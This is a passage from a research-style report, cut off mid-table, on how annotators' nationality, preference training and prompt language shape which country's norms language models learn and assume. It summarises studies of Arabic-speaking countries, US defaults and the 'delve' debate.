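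Researchers more often want to know whether one country is stricter overall. Having each annotator judge more texts helps only up to a point, because some people are stricter than others about everything. Suppose that the average annotator in a country calls 40% of texts offensive, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between annotators (again an invented figure). With n annotators, the estimate of the country's average would still vary by about 15/√n points depending on who was recruited, however many texts they read. For three annotators, that is about 9 points.

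By the same conventions as before, this gives the smallest difference between two countries that a study would probably detect:

| Annotators per country | Smallest detectable difference | A study of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34 points | *GENDIS* |
| 15 | 15 points | *EPIC* |
| 100 | 6 points | Davani and colleagues |
| 500 | 3 points | Zhang and colleagues (balanced subset) |

The first row is optimistic, since the approximation is poor for such small groups. With three people per country, finding no difference is only weak evidence that national norms are the same. Around 100 people per country seems a reasonable minimum for comparing national norms, and it is achievable, since CREHate and D3CODE both reached it in nearly every country. Checking whether a translation sounds natural requires far fewer people, because native speakers mostly agree.

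These numbers are based on the assumption that the annotators are a random sample of the country. Volunteers on a platform are not a random sample, and recruiting more of them does not make them one. Zhang and colleagues separately surveyed 15,000 people in five countries through the polling company YouGov, which matched each sample to the country's population by age, gender, education and region. This is closer to how a values survey works, but it costs more and depends on a polling company being active in the country.

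### What statistics can repair

If a pool has the wrong mix of countries, researchers can give some people's answers more weight. For example, if 80 annotators come from country A and 20 from country B, but the two countries should count equally, each person from A receives a weight of 0.625 and each person from B a weight of 2.5. In the earlier example, these weights would lower the estimated share who find the text offensive from 62% to 50%, the correct average of 70% and 30%.

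The correction makes the result less precise, because it now depends heavily on 20 people. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 64, so the 100 annotators provide as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. If only two of the 100 came from B, it would be about 8, and if none did, no weighting could recover B's views. Reweighting PRISM to match the world's population would leave one person in Kuwait and one in Sudan representing nearly the whole Arab world.

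Reweighting also cannot correct for unrecorded differences between a country's recruits and their compatriots, such as an interest in technology. Even a recorded difference can be too large to correct. Only three of CREHate's 173 South African annotators were over 60. Only about five of its 166 American annotators were in their twenties, so any comparison of young Americans with young South Africans would depend on those few Americans.

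A multilevel model is more flexible because it estimates several sources of variation at once. For example, it can treat each rating as the sum of an overall average and the effects of the country, the individual annotator and the text. This prevents one very strict person from making a whole country look strict. Davani and colleagues cite Homan and colleagues, who used such models to measure how judgments of chatbot safety differ between demographic groups.

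When a country has few annotators, the model moves its estimate towards the average of all countries. The share of the observed difference that it keeps is

t² / (t² + s²/n)

where t is the standard deviation between countries, s the standard deviation between people and n the number of annotators. If t is 5 points and s is 15, a country with 100 annotators keeps 92% of its difference from the average, and a country with three keeps 25%. Three Uruguayans who are 20 points stricter than average would therefore count as evidence that Uruguay is 5 points stricter. This is a sensible guess, because three people could easily be unusual. But it also means that the countries with the fewest annotators will look most like everyone else, and a reader may take the lack of data for a lack of difference.

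Neither method can separate two causes that always occur together. All of CREHate's Singaporean annotators, and no others, were recruited through Tictag, so no statistical model can determine how much of Singapore's difference is due to the country and how much to the platform. Recruiting some Singaporeans through another platform would have made this possible. Likewise, an analyst can reweight Community Alignment by age or gender within France, but would need new annotators to add the norms of Dakar or Montreal.

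## How preference training passes on the norms of its annotators

Developers use annotators' judgments to train models as well as to test them, so one country's idea of politeness or offence can reach users in every country that shares the language.

### From choices to behaviour

A base model has only been through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example requests with good answers, and it learns to write similar answers. Preference training normally follows.

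Suppose that someone asks in Spanish how to turn down a dinner invitation. The model writes two replies, one blunt and one with a brief apology, and an annotator picks the better one. From many thousands of such choices, developers can fit a reward model, a second program that gives every answer a score. They adjust the scores until they predict the annotators' choices as well as possible, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

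P(a chosen over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 0.85 predicts that 70% of choices go to a, and a lead of 2.2 predicts 90%. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to give higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same formula to the chatbot itself rather than to a separate reward model, making chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

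Either method can turn a modest preference into nearly uniform behaviour. If training ran to completion, the chatbot's odds of giving answer a instead of b would be

new odds = old odds × e^([r(a) − r(b)]/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and is often 0.1. If 62% of annotators choose the blunt reply, its lead is 0.49. A model that used to give the two replies equally often would then give the blunt one about 99% of the time. Real training stops well short of this, but it pushes in the same direction.

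### Two countries without a label

A figure of 62% could come from the mixed pool in the previous section, where 80% of annotators are from country A and 20% are from country B. In A, 70% choose the blunt reply, while in B only 30% do. The reward model receives the request and the replies but not the annotator's country, so it fits a single lead of 0.49 for the blunt reply. If the request included the country, the model could learn a lead of 0.85 for A and a deficit of 0.85 for B, and the chatbot could answer users in each country differently. Because the request doesn't include it, users in B get the reply that most people around them like less.

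*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information "hidden context". It proves that ordinary preference learning combines the conflicting choices like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often, on average, each beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers.

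A Borda count does not always follow the majority. Suppose that the developers add a third reply with a long apology, and that 60% of annotators now come from A and 40% from B. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all annotators within a country agree. Annotators in A rank the replies blunt, brief apology, long apology. Those in B rank them brief apology, long apology, blunt.

| Reply | Beats blunt | Beats brief apology | Beats long apology | Average |
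|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Brief apology | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long apology | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The brief apology gets the highest score, although 60% of annotators prefer the blunt reply to it. If the developers had never included the long apology, the blunt reply would have won 60 to 40. The norm a model learns therefore depends on which answers the developers offer for comparison as well as on who compares them.

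The smaller country benefits in this example, but it does worse when its people care much more about the outcome than the majority does, because a choice between two answers does not show how strongly someone feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the few who need the money. Similarly, if 80% of annotators find a phrase a little friendlier and the 20% from another country find it deeply insulting, training favors the phrase. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit of an answer from comparisons alone.

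Pooling doesn't cause this damage when annotators disagree only because of random noise that affects all answers equally. But national differences are rarely like that, because they concern particular phrases and subjects.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that some unrecorded factor divides the annotators. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Judging answers by the low end of their predicted range reduced this to 13%. They did not test differences between countries. The method could flag replies on which Mexicans and Spaniards disagree, but the chatbot would still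 need information about which country the user is in.

### Which stage of training changes whom a model serves

A chatbot that leans towards American norms may have learned them from its pretraining text, its fine-tuning examples or its preference data. Researchers cannot separate these causes by testing only the finished chatbot, but they can by testing the same model after each training stage, if the developer has released the intermediate versions.

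*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared nine models in this way. All were versions of Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B, two small models from 2023. In one test, the models read transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word, and had to name the word. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian.

The base models guessed only about 5 to 8% of the words, with almost no difference between the three groups of conversations. Supervised fine-tuning improved the guesses for every group, but unequally. One fine-tuned version of Mistral improved by 29.3 percentage points on American conversations, 20.3 on Nigerian ones and 15.2 on Indian ones. Across the models, the gap between groups grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Preference training changed these results much less, and its only significant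 effect on the Mistral models was a further gain on American conversations. The game measures whether a model understands people, not whether it shares their norms, but a model that misunderstands Indian users will serve them worse.

Ryan and colleagues also gave the models 245 opinion questions that people in seven countries had answered in surveys. The Llama 2 base model agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans, while the finished chatbot agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. Llama 2's lean towards American rather than Jordanian opinion grew from 0.3 points in the base model to 4.5 in the chatbot, but its agreement with Germans and Australians relative to Americans did not change significantly. The other models showed similar trends. Because Meta did not release the intermediate version of Llama 2, nobody outside the company can tell how much of its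 shift came from preference training.

People supplied the preferences for only one of the four finished chatbots, Llama 2 Chat. GPT-4 judged the answers for the other three. Any human norms in those judgments came through another company's model, so there would be no list of annotators' nationalities for those three chatbots.

A separate test shows that a biased reward model does not necessarily produce an equally biased chatbot. Ryan and colleagues took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and used the Starling chatbot's reward model to score answers naming each of 181 countries. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.85 with how favourably Americans had rated countries in a 2023 Gallup poll. But the chatbot itself still ranked countries much as its base model did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that such questions rarely came up during preference training, so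 the reward model's bias on them had no effect. Auditing only the reward model could therefore overstate the bias that its chatbot learns.

### Newer models and synthetic preferences

Newer comparisons between training stages also point to supervised fine-tuning. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) scores models for several varieties of English at successive stages. For Zephyr, one of the chatbots that Ryan and colleagues tested, the score for British English fell from 0.193 in the base model to 0.125 after supervised fine-tuning and stayed there after DPO. If fine-tuning examples come mostly from one variety, adding more diverse annotators at the preference stage may come too late to make much difference.

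Developers increasingly do much of this stage without annotators. OLMo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), a study of brand recommendations, half of OLMo 3's preference pairs compare an answer from Qwen 3 32B, a Chinese model, with one from a much smaller model. The developers count the larger model's answer as the better one without anyone judging the pair.

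The study found no clear sign that DPO passed Qwen's tastes on to OLMo. DPO moved the two OLMo models tested by −4 and +3 percentage points towards Qwen's favourite brands, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. Brands are not moral norms, so the result is only a hint, but it suggests that a model can learn from another model's answers without copying all its preferences.

Later training can also affect which norms a model will state. Zahraei and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 29 sensitive survey questions about topics such as homosexuality and domestic violence. It refused to answer 9% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 19% after DPO and 36% after a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The answers it did give became slightly more accurate between the first two stages and then stayed about the same, so the training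 had evidently not erased the model's information about people's opinions.

Zahraei and colleagues could partly observe this knowledge by examining the probabilities a model assigned to the permitted answers when it refused to respond. Across their 26 models, these hidden estimates matched the survey results slightly better than the answers models gave freely, with an average score of 0.718 compared with 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match. The refused and answered questions were different, so some of this gap may reflect how hard the questions were.

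On the sensitive questions, the models' answers scored 0.73 for Palestine and 0.53 for Algeria, a gap of a fifth of the answer scale between two Arabic-speaking populations. Palestine also had the highest refusal rate, at 35%, which a test that counts only the answers would not measure.

### Did annotators teach models to "delve"?

After ChatGPT's release, readers noticed that it overused certain words, above all "delve". The best-known claim about annotators' nationality is Alex Hern's explanation in the Guardian in April 2024. He wrote that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and that African workers had passed it on to the model through their feedback.

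Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched for "delve" and 20 words like it in the International Corpus of English, which has comparable samples from many countries. They found no variety of English in which these words were especially common. This is weak evidence against Hern's claim, because most of the national samples contain only about a million words. In news writing before ChatGPT, "delve into" appeared about 1.5 times per million words, so a sample of that size might contain it once or twice.

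A larger news corpus gives a similar result. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, reports that "delve into" is most frequent in several Asian countries, including Malaysia and India, and that Nigeria and Ghana are not near the top. But the corpus runs from 2010 to the present, and the phrase nearly tripled in frequency in 2023. If the comparison between countries includes recent years, it may partly measure where journalists use AI. The corpus also contains news rather than business English. Hern's claim about Nigeria therefore lacks support, though neither corpus rules it out.

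A separate question from the annotators' nationality is whether preference training causes the overuse at all. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compares how two versions of a small Llama model continued nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the finished version 51 times. "Underscore" rose from 4 to 125. The finished version had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison does not isolate preference training.

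Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people in countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines, where companies often hire annotators. About 90% were from Africa. Participants chose between abstracts of equal length, one of which contained more of the words that the finished model favours. After careless participants were excluded, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% of them favoured the version with more of these words. By the formula above, complete training on such a preference could turn an even split into about 72 to 28, so a tiny bias among annotators might become noticeable in a model.

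The statistical evidence for the bias is weaker than it looks from the main test, which treats all 4,039 choices as independent even though each participant made up to 20 of them. A second analysis, which allows for differences between participants and between texts, has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The excess over 50% is therefore only 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a deviation that large about one time in eight. An earlier experiment with 201 people in India was inconclusive, and its participants tended to reject abstracts that opened with "delve".

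Neither experiment can show that nationality matters, because neither has a comparison group from Britain or the United States. The larger one also did not test "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed texts containing the most notorious words. They list age, location, dialect and the task itself as possible explanations. Hurried annotators anywhere might take formal words as a sign of quality.

The habit also appears in other languages. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), also by Juzek, compares text by GPT-4.1 with human news writing. In 24 of the languages, the model overuses a verb meaning something like "emphasise". *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) offers a possible reason. If models acquire these habits from mostly English preference data, the words they overuse in other languages should resemble translations of the English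 ones. In that case, annotators who don't read Korean could influence how a model writes it.

### Training on preferences from 22 Arab countries

Training experiments can test the effect of preference data more directly, because researchers can change only the data and keep the same starting model. Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, did this with ArabPref, a set of preferred and discouraged behaviours for each of the 22 Arab League countries. For example, the preferred answer about alcohol is to avoid it entirely in Saudi Arabia, but that it is accepted in most restaurants in Lebanon. A model can learn both answers because every request names its country. Without the name, they would conflict, as in the pooled example above.

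Liang and colleagues trained three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and the Arabic-adapted Jais 7B. GPT-4o rated the models' answers for cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5, using a reference answer. Jais and Qwen also took a multiple-choice test with 992 questions in each language. The table shows their results before and after DPO on ArabPref alone.

| Model and language | Appropriateness before | Appropriateness after | Multiple choice before | Multiple choice after |
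|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais, English | 3.41 | 4.33 | 49.6% | 52.6% |
| Jais, Arabic | 3.40 | 4.24 | 39.4% | 40.2% |
| Qwen, English | 3.41 | 4.26 | 63.3% | 67.0% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 3.89 | 4.01 | 57.6% | 58.0% |

Llama's appropriateness rating also rose, from 3.23 to 3.78 in English and from 3.13 to 3.49 in Arabic. Preference data can change how a model answers questions about conduct even when the pretraining text stays the same.

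The two measures give different results for how much the models learned. On the Arabic multiple-choice test, Jais gained about eight correct answers and Qwen about four. GPT-4o may have rewarded answers partly for resembling the reference in style, since Gemini, another AI model, had worded both the training and the test behaviours. Training Jais on the Arabic part of CARE, an older and more general preference dataset, raised its Arabic multiple-choice score by 6.2 points, compared with 0.8 for ArabPref. Country-specific preferences were therefore not the most effective training data for every model, even on a test of country-specific behaviour.

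Native speakers from Egypt, Syria, Morocco, the United Arab Emirates and Tunisia rated a sample of answers in each language to check GPT-4o's judgments. Their ratings of appropriateness correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 in English and 0.67 in Arabic. This is respectable agreement, but the check did not cover the other 17 countries. GPT-4o also gave nearly identical ratings when asked three times, but this consistency does not show that its ratings are accurate for the unchecked countries, such as Mauritania.

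Liang and colleagues do not report the gains country by country. Of the 3,300 English test items for the ratings, 329 come from Egypt and 32 from Somalia, so the average over all items could rise even if answers about Somalia got worse. The multiple-choice test has only 27 questions about Libya, so a single answer moves that country's score by almost 4 points. Separate results would be noisy for the countries with the fewest items but still informative for Egypt, Tunisia or Jordan.

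The language of the training data made little difference. Training Jais only on the English half of ArabPref raised its average rating in Arabic, across appropriateness, general quality and fluency, from 3.54 to 4.20. Training it only on the Arabic half raised the rating to 4.14. If preferences transfer between languages this easily, recruiting annotators who speak the user's language does not ensure that the model follows their norms, because English preference data from elsewhere can shape the same answers.

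Even this experiment does not isolate the effect of the annotators' nationality. ArabPref's answers contain information about each country, so a model may improve by learning facts as well as preferences. A cleaner test would give identical pairs of answers to panels in, say, Mexico and Spain, train one copy of a model on each panel's choices, and compare the two copies. None of the experiments described here does this. Lee and colleagues' hate-speech dataset, in which annotators from five countries labelled the same English posts, would allow a small version of this test.

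## Which country a model assumes when it is given only a language

All training requests in ArabPref name a country, but people who write to a chatbot in Arabic or Spanish often don't say where they live. A country-conditioned prompt names the country whose norms the model should report or follow. With a language-only prompt, the model has to infer a country from the language, use a default or answer in general terms. MultiTP and many other language-level evaluations use language-only prompts, so their scores partly depend on what the model assumes.

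Suppose someone asks in Spanish whether it is rude to arrive half an hour late for dinner. Researchers can find the model's default by checking which country's norms the answer fits best. They can ask the same question in French to see whether the implied country changes. They can also add "in Chile" or "in Spain" to test whether the answers reflect differences between countries that share a language. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it might drop American norms when the prompt is in Spanish but still describe the same norms for Chile and Spain.

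### Default answers to questions of fact

Defaults are easiest to observe with facts, because researchers know the correct answer for each country. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, asked 32 models 44 questions, such as what the emergency phone number is or when the tax year ends. They asked in 12 languages without naming a country, and collected the correct answers for 49 combinations of language and country. For each language other than English, they calculated

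US bias = share of responses that include the American answer − share expected by coincidence

The second term is needed because some countries have the same answer as the United States. In Indonesia, for example, the legal drinking age is also 21, so a model's answer of 21 in Indonesian is not evidence that it assumes the United States by default.

On average, the models included the American answer in 50% of responses, while coincidence would account for only 26%. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. But the models replaced the local answer with the American one in only 6.5% of responses. More often (17.5%), they gave the correct local answer and added the American one unprompted, for example by listing several countries' dialling codes.

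The models also favoured some countries over others that share the same language. Mor-Lan and colleagues measured this by dividing each country's share of the models' answers by the share it would have if the models favoured no country, so a score above 1 means over-representation.

| Language | Over-represented | Under-represented |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | United States, Spain, Mexico, Argentina | Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua, El Salvador |
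| English | United States | South Africa, New Zealand, Australia |
| French | France | Haiti, Congo, Mali |

Countries with more speakers tended to score higher, by about 0.19 for each tenfold increase. By that estimate Mexico would score only about 0.3 higher than Uruguay, although it has nearly forty times as many people. Population explains 41% of the variation between countries, and other causes, such as how much text each country has put online, could explain much of the rest.

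Training a model to follow instructions increased its US bias but made its answers represent countries that share a language more evenly. Instruction-tuned models list more answers per question, which gives small countries a better chance of appearing, but the extra answer is often the American one. A test that measured only the balance between Spanish-speaking countries would count this training as an improvement.

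An AI judge scored the responses and agreed with human reviewers on 92% of a sample of 80. The test does not include Arabic, and it covers facts rather than norms. Similarly, *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports that models mostly write American English when the prompt names no variety, and that asking for British English does not reliably stop them.

### When a new language implies a new country

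Prompts about law and public services show more clearly that the language of a prompt can change which country a model assumes. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones, 60 short topics in English and in Chinese, such as legal protections against discrimination. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's institutions each of the 2,520 responses relied on, and a second annotator agreed on 83% of a sample of 150.

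When the prompt gave no further instructions, many responses compared several countries or stayed general. The American developers' models assumed the United States in 29% of their English responses and China in 43% of their Chinese ones. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed one country more often. The table shows the percentage of responses that assumed each country under that instruction.

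| Developer and prompt language | United States | China | Another single country or region | No single one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, English | 70 | 1 | 21 | 8 |
| American, Chinese | 0 | 59 | 1 | 40 |
| Chinese, English | 81 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Chinese, Chinese | 6 | 46 | 1 | 47 |

The language of the prompt affected which country a model assumed far more than the developer's location did. When prompted in English, models from Chinese developers assumed the United States more often than models from American developers did. Each of the seven models showed the contrast between the two languages.

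These results do not necessarily conflict with the American default that Mor-Lan and colleagues found outside English, because the two studies counted different things. Mor-Lan and colleagues counted every response that included the American answer, even in a list. Wang and Suresh recorded only the country each response mainly relied on, and put lists in a separate category. A model answering in Chinese can assume China and still mention the United States as an example.

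In both languages, the models usually assumed the largest country. The Chinese prompts used simplified characters, which are also standard in Singapore, yet the models almost never assumed any single country other than China. For an English speaker in Nairobi or a Chinese speaker in Singapore, a response that assumes one country will usually assume the wrong one.

These findings may not carry over from questions about institutions to questions about norms. A question about tax, for example, pushes a model towards assuming a country because every tax rule belongs to one, but a model can answer a question about lateness or swearing without assuming any country.

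### The default in everyday norms

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared five models' answers to English survey questions with the answers of people in many countries. The models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

Eriksson and colleagues examined newer models' defaults for ordinary behaviour, using the Global Study of Everyday Norms as their benchmark. They first asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating for every scenario in each of the survey's 90 societies. They then asked for ratings with no society named, and compared each model's default ratings with its own estimates to find which society they most resembled. They measured distance as the average difference in points on the survey's scale, which is five points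 wide.

| Model | Closest named society | Distance to it | Distance to the average of all 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | United States | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Australia | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 0.11 | 0.23 |

For Claude Opus 4.6, the United States came second at 0.17, almost level with Australia. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest matches. The models' portrayals of the United States ranked only between 40th and 81st of the 90 societies in closeness to the average of the others, so it did not come out on top merely because the models portrayed it as typical.

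But the default ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual survey answers. When Eriksson and colleagues ranked the 90 societies by how closely their survey ratings matched the default, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. The models therefore represent the United States inaccurately. Across all societies, their estimates differed from the survey results by an average of 0.68 to 0.93 points, several times the distances in the table, and tended to be too strict.

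A claim that a model "defaults to American norms" can mean that its answers match how it portrays Americans, or that they match how Americans actually answer. *Multilingual != Multicultural* defines US-centred bias in terms of surveyed American values, so a model could closely match its own portrayal of Americans and still not count as US-centric. Such a model might not serve American users well either.

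Zahraei and colleagues found a compatible result in a study of 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. When the prompts named no nationality, most models' answers fell outside the range of answers they gave for any of those countries. The researchers take this as a sign of a Western default, which is plausible but unconfirmed, because the study included no Western country for comparison.

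### How well models distinguish named societies

Even when given the country, all four models in Eriksson and colleagues' study made the 90 societies look far too similar. For each scenario, the researchers divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. The mean ratio was between 0.43 and 0.49, so the models' estimates varied less than half as much as the survey averages. Correcting for sampling noise in the survey raised the ratio only to between 0.47 and 0.54.

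Within a single society, the models spread their ratings of the 150 scenarios more widely than people did, so they were not simply avoiding extreme numbers. They also ranked the behaviours by acceptability roughly as people did, with estimates that correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87 within a society. They were much worse at estimating which societies are stricter about a given scenario, where the average correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33.

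GPT-5's correlation across societies depended heavily on the behavior. It was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.12 for using a mobile phone and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. A test made up of sexual and religious controversies could therefore make a model look much better informed about daily life in different countries than it is.

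The survey's participants were mostly students, but this doesn't seem to explain the errors. When the prompt asked GPT-5 about university students in particular, its average correlation with the students' ratings rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

Most of these prompts were in English. To see whether the local language would help, the researchers repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in a language used for the survey there. The table gives the spread of the model's estimates relative to the survey, and how much of a surveyed difference the model recovered in the right direction. The ideal value of both is 1.

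| Model | Spread, English | Spread, local language | Recovered, English | Recovered, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

Local languages modestly improved the accuracy of all four models, reducing the average error by 0.02 to 0.11 points. Claude Opus 4.6's estimates became twice as spread out, but the share of the real differences it recovered rose by only 0.12.

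A model's ratings can spread further apart across countries even when it knows nothing more about those countries. Suppose a model gives lower ratings whenever it works in Turkish, whichever society it is rating. If researchers ask about Turkey in Turkish and Germany in German, Turkey will look stricter even if the model doesn't know how Turks and Germans differ.

Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by asking about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. For Claude Opus 4.6, using each country's own language instead of English raised the spread from 0.41 to 0.80, but the share recovered stayed at about 0.4. The share rose for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and fell for GPT-5, but none of these changes was clearly larger than chance. An effect of the language can therefore look like knowledge of the country when an evaluation asks about each country in its own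 language.

### Algeria and Saudi Arabia

Among the 16 societies, only Algeria and Saudi Arabia shared a language and a questionnaire, so an Arabic prompt alone could not make a model's estimates for the two differ. For each scenario, the researchers compared the difference each model estimated with the difference in the survey. A slope of 1 between the two would mean that the model recovered the surveyed difference in full, and a slope of 0 would mean that its estimates were unrelated to the surveyed difference.

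The slopes ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic. At the highest slope, 0.10, a scenario that Saudis rated one point lower than Algerians would lower the model's estimate for Saudi Arabia by only a tenth of a point. None of the four models could reproduce how these two Arabic-speaking societies differ, even though the prompts named them.

The comparison is small and somewhat biased against the models. It covers 28 scenarios because the Saudi survey omitted questions about kissing, the behaviour on which models track national differences best. Noise in the survey averages also pulls the slopes towards zero, though this is unlikely to explain such low results in all four models. One pair of countries can't show how models handle other shared languages. Still, this is the most direct evidence available on everyday norms, and it counts against assuming that a model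 with a good "Arabic" score reproduces the differences between Algerian and Saudi norms.

### One answer for fourteen countries

Zahraei and colleagues covered more Arabic-speaking countries and asked many more questions, though about values and politics rather than everyday conduct. Their prompts specified a country, either by telling the model to imagine being, say, Moroccan or by asking how an average Moroccan would respond. They gave each prompt in English and in the country's main language, which was Arabic for 14 countries, Persian for Iran and Turkish for Turkey.

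When asked in English, models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 46.5% of the questions. In Arabic, that rose to 66.5%. Some identical answers are harmless, because models choose whole numbers. If the true averages in two countries are 2.7 and 3.2 on a four-point scale, 3 is the best answer for both. But rounding applies equally in both languages, so it cannot explain the 20-percentage-point increase.

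The standard deviation of the model's answers between countries was also lower in Arabic than in English, by 33.5% when the prompt asked about an average citizen and by 15.7% when the model had to imagine being a citizen. In Arabic, the model gave almost the same answers for countries as different as Iraq and Sudan, although people's survey responses differ considerably between the 14 countries.

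Some models lost more of the variation between countries than others. The spread fell by 51.9% in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 22.6% in ALLaM, a model trained specifically for Arabic. It rose by 65.5% in the base version of OLMo 3 32B. More variation is useful only if it resembles the variation between the countries' people, and this increase is unlikely to be a sign of better knowledge, since the researchers attribute it to the model's inability to process Arabic consistently.

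The researchers also looked for a cause inside three small models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many components called features, and checked which features were active for each language or country. They scored each match from 0 to 1 using F1, which is high when a feature is active for most prompts with a given label and few other prompts. The best language features averaged 0.30 to 0.34, and the best country features averaged 0.12 to 0.15. One feature was active for nearly every prompt in Arabic script, whichever country the prompt named.

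This supports the idea that Arabic obscures the country, but the comparison favours language because F1 tends to be higher for common labels. If the 16 countries appear equally often, a feature active for every prompt will score about 0.12 for any one country and far more for Arabic, which covers 14 of them. The low country scores still suggest that the tool found hardly any country-specific features, but the higher language scores may partly reflect how common Arabic was in the data.

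### Weak Arabic or a shared language?

Models may also treat the 14 countries alike because they understand Arabic less well than English. A model that only partly understands a question has less information for adapting its answer to Tunisia or Kuwait. Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate cultural understanding from language ability.

The accuracy results suggest that the models' language ability plays some part. Switching from English to the local language lowered the models' match with the surveys by an average of 0.050 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss was smallest for Arabic, at 0.016 to 0.033 depending on how the prompt named the country, and larger for Persian (0.036 to 0.092) and Turkish (0.054 to 0.076). Persian and Turkish each stood for only one country in the study, so confusion between countries that share a language cannot explain why their losses were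 largest.

ALLaM's smaller loss of spread fits either explanation, because training on more Arabic text could both improve a model's Arabic and teach it more about individual Arab countries.

Spanish would be a better test than Arabic because models generally handle it well and some twenty countries share it. If country differences shrank in Spanish as much as in Arabic, poor language skills would be an unlikely cause. If they shrank less, the Arabic result would be weaker evidence about shared languages in general.

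### The language of the question and of the instructions

A survey prompt usually contains an instruction, such as whose perspective to take, and a survey question, called an item. Most studies translate both, so readers can't tell whether the language of the instruction or the language of the item affects the model's answers.

Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, translated them separately for JEV, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. JEV receives a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option instead of text, so researchers need not interpret refusals or long replies. Its developer says it is trained mainly on English and is less accurate in other languages.

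The study compared Saudi Arabia with the United States. JEV answered 24 items about work and life as 12 described Saudis and 12 matching Americans, such as a young woman or an elderly man from each country, and also with nobody described. The items belong to a questionnaire by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores groups on six dimensions, including individualism and respect for hierarchy. Asseri and Asseri then compared two sets of six differences:

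d = JEV's scores as Saudis − JEV's scores as Americans

h = Hofstede's score for Saudi Arabia − his score for the United States

From these they calculated how far JEV moved in the right direction, and how far its differences were from Hofstede's overall:

share covered = (d · h) / |h|²

discrepancy = |d − h| / |h|

Here |h| is the length of h, and d · h multiplies the two sets dimension by dimension and adds the results. A perfect match would have a share of 100% and a discrepancy of 0%. A model that answered identically for both countries would have a share of 0% and a discrepancy of 100%.

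In the main set-up, JEV covered 87% of the difference in English and 62% in Arabic. The discrepancy was about 60% in both languages, largely because JEV reversed one dimension, long-term orientation. Its national contrast was therefore weaker in Arabic but no less accurate overall.

The researchers tried every combination of languages in a second set-up, which used instructions written like a chatbot prompt. The table shows the share covered.

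| | English instructions | Arabic instructions |
|---|---|---|
| English items | 103.5% | 97.2% |
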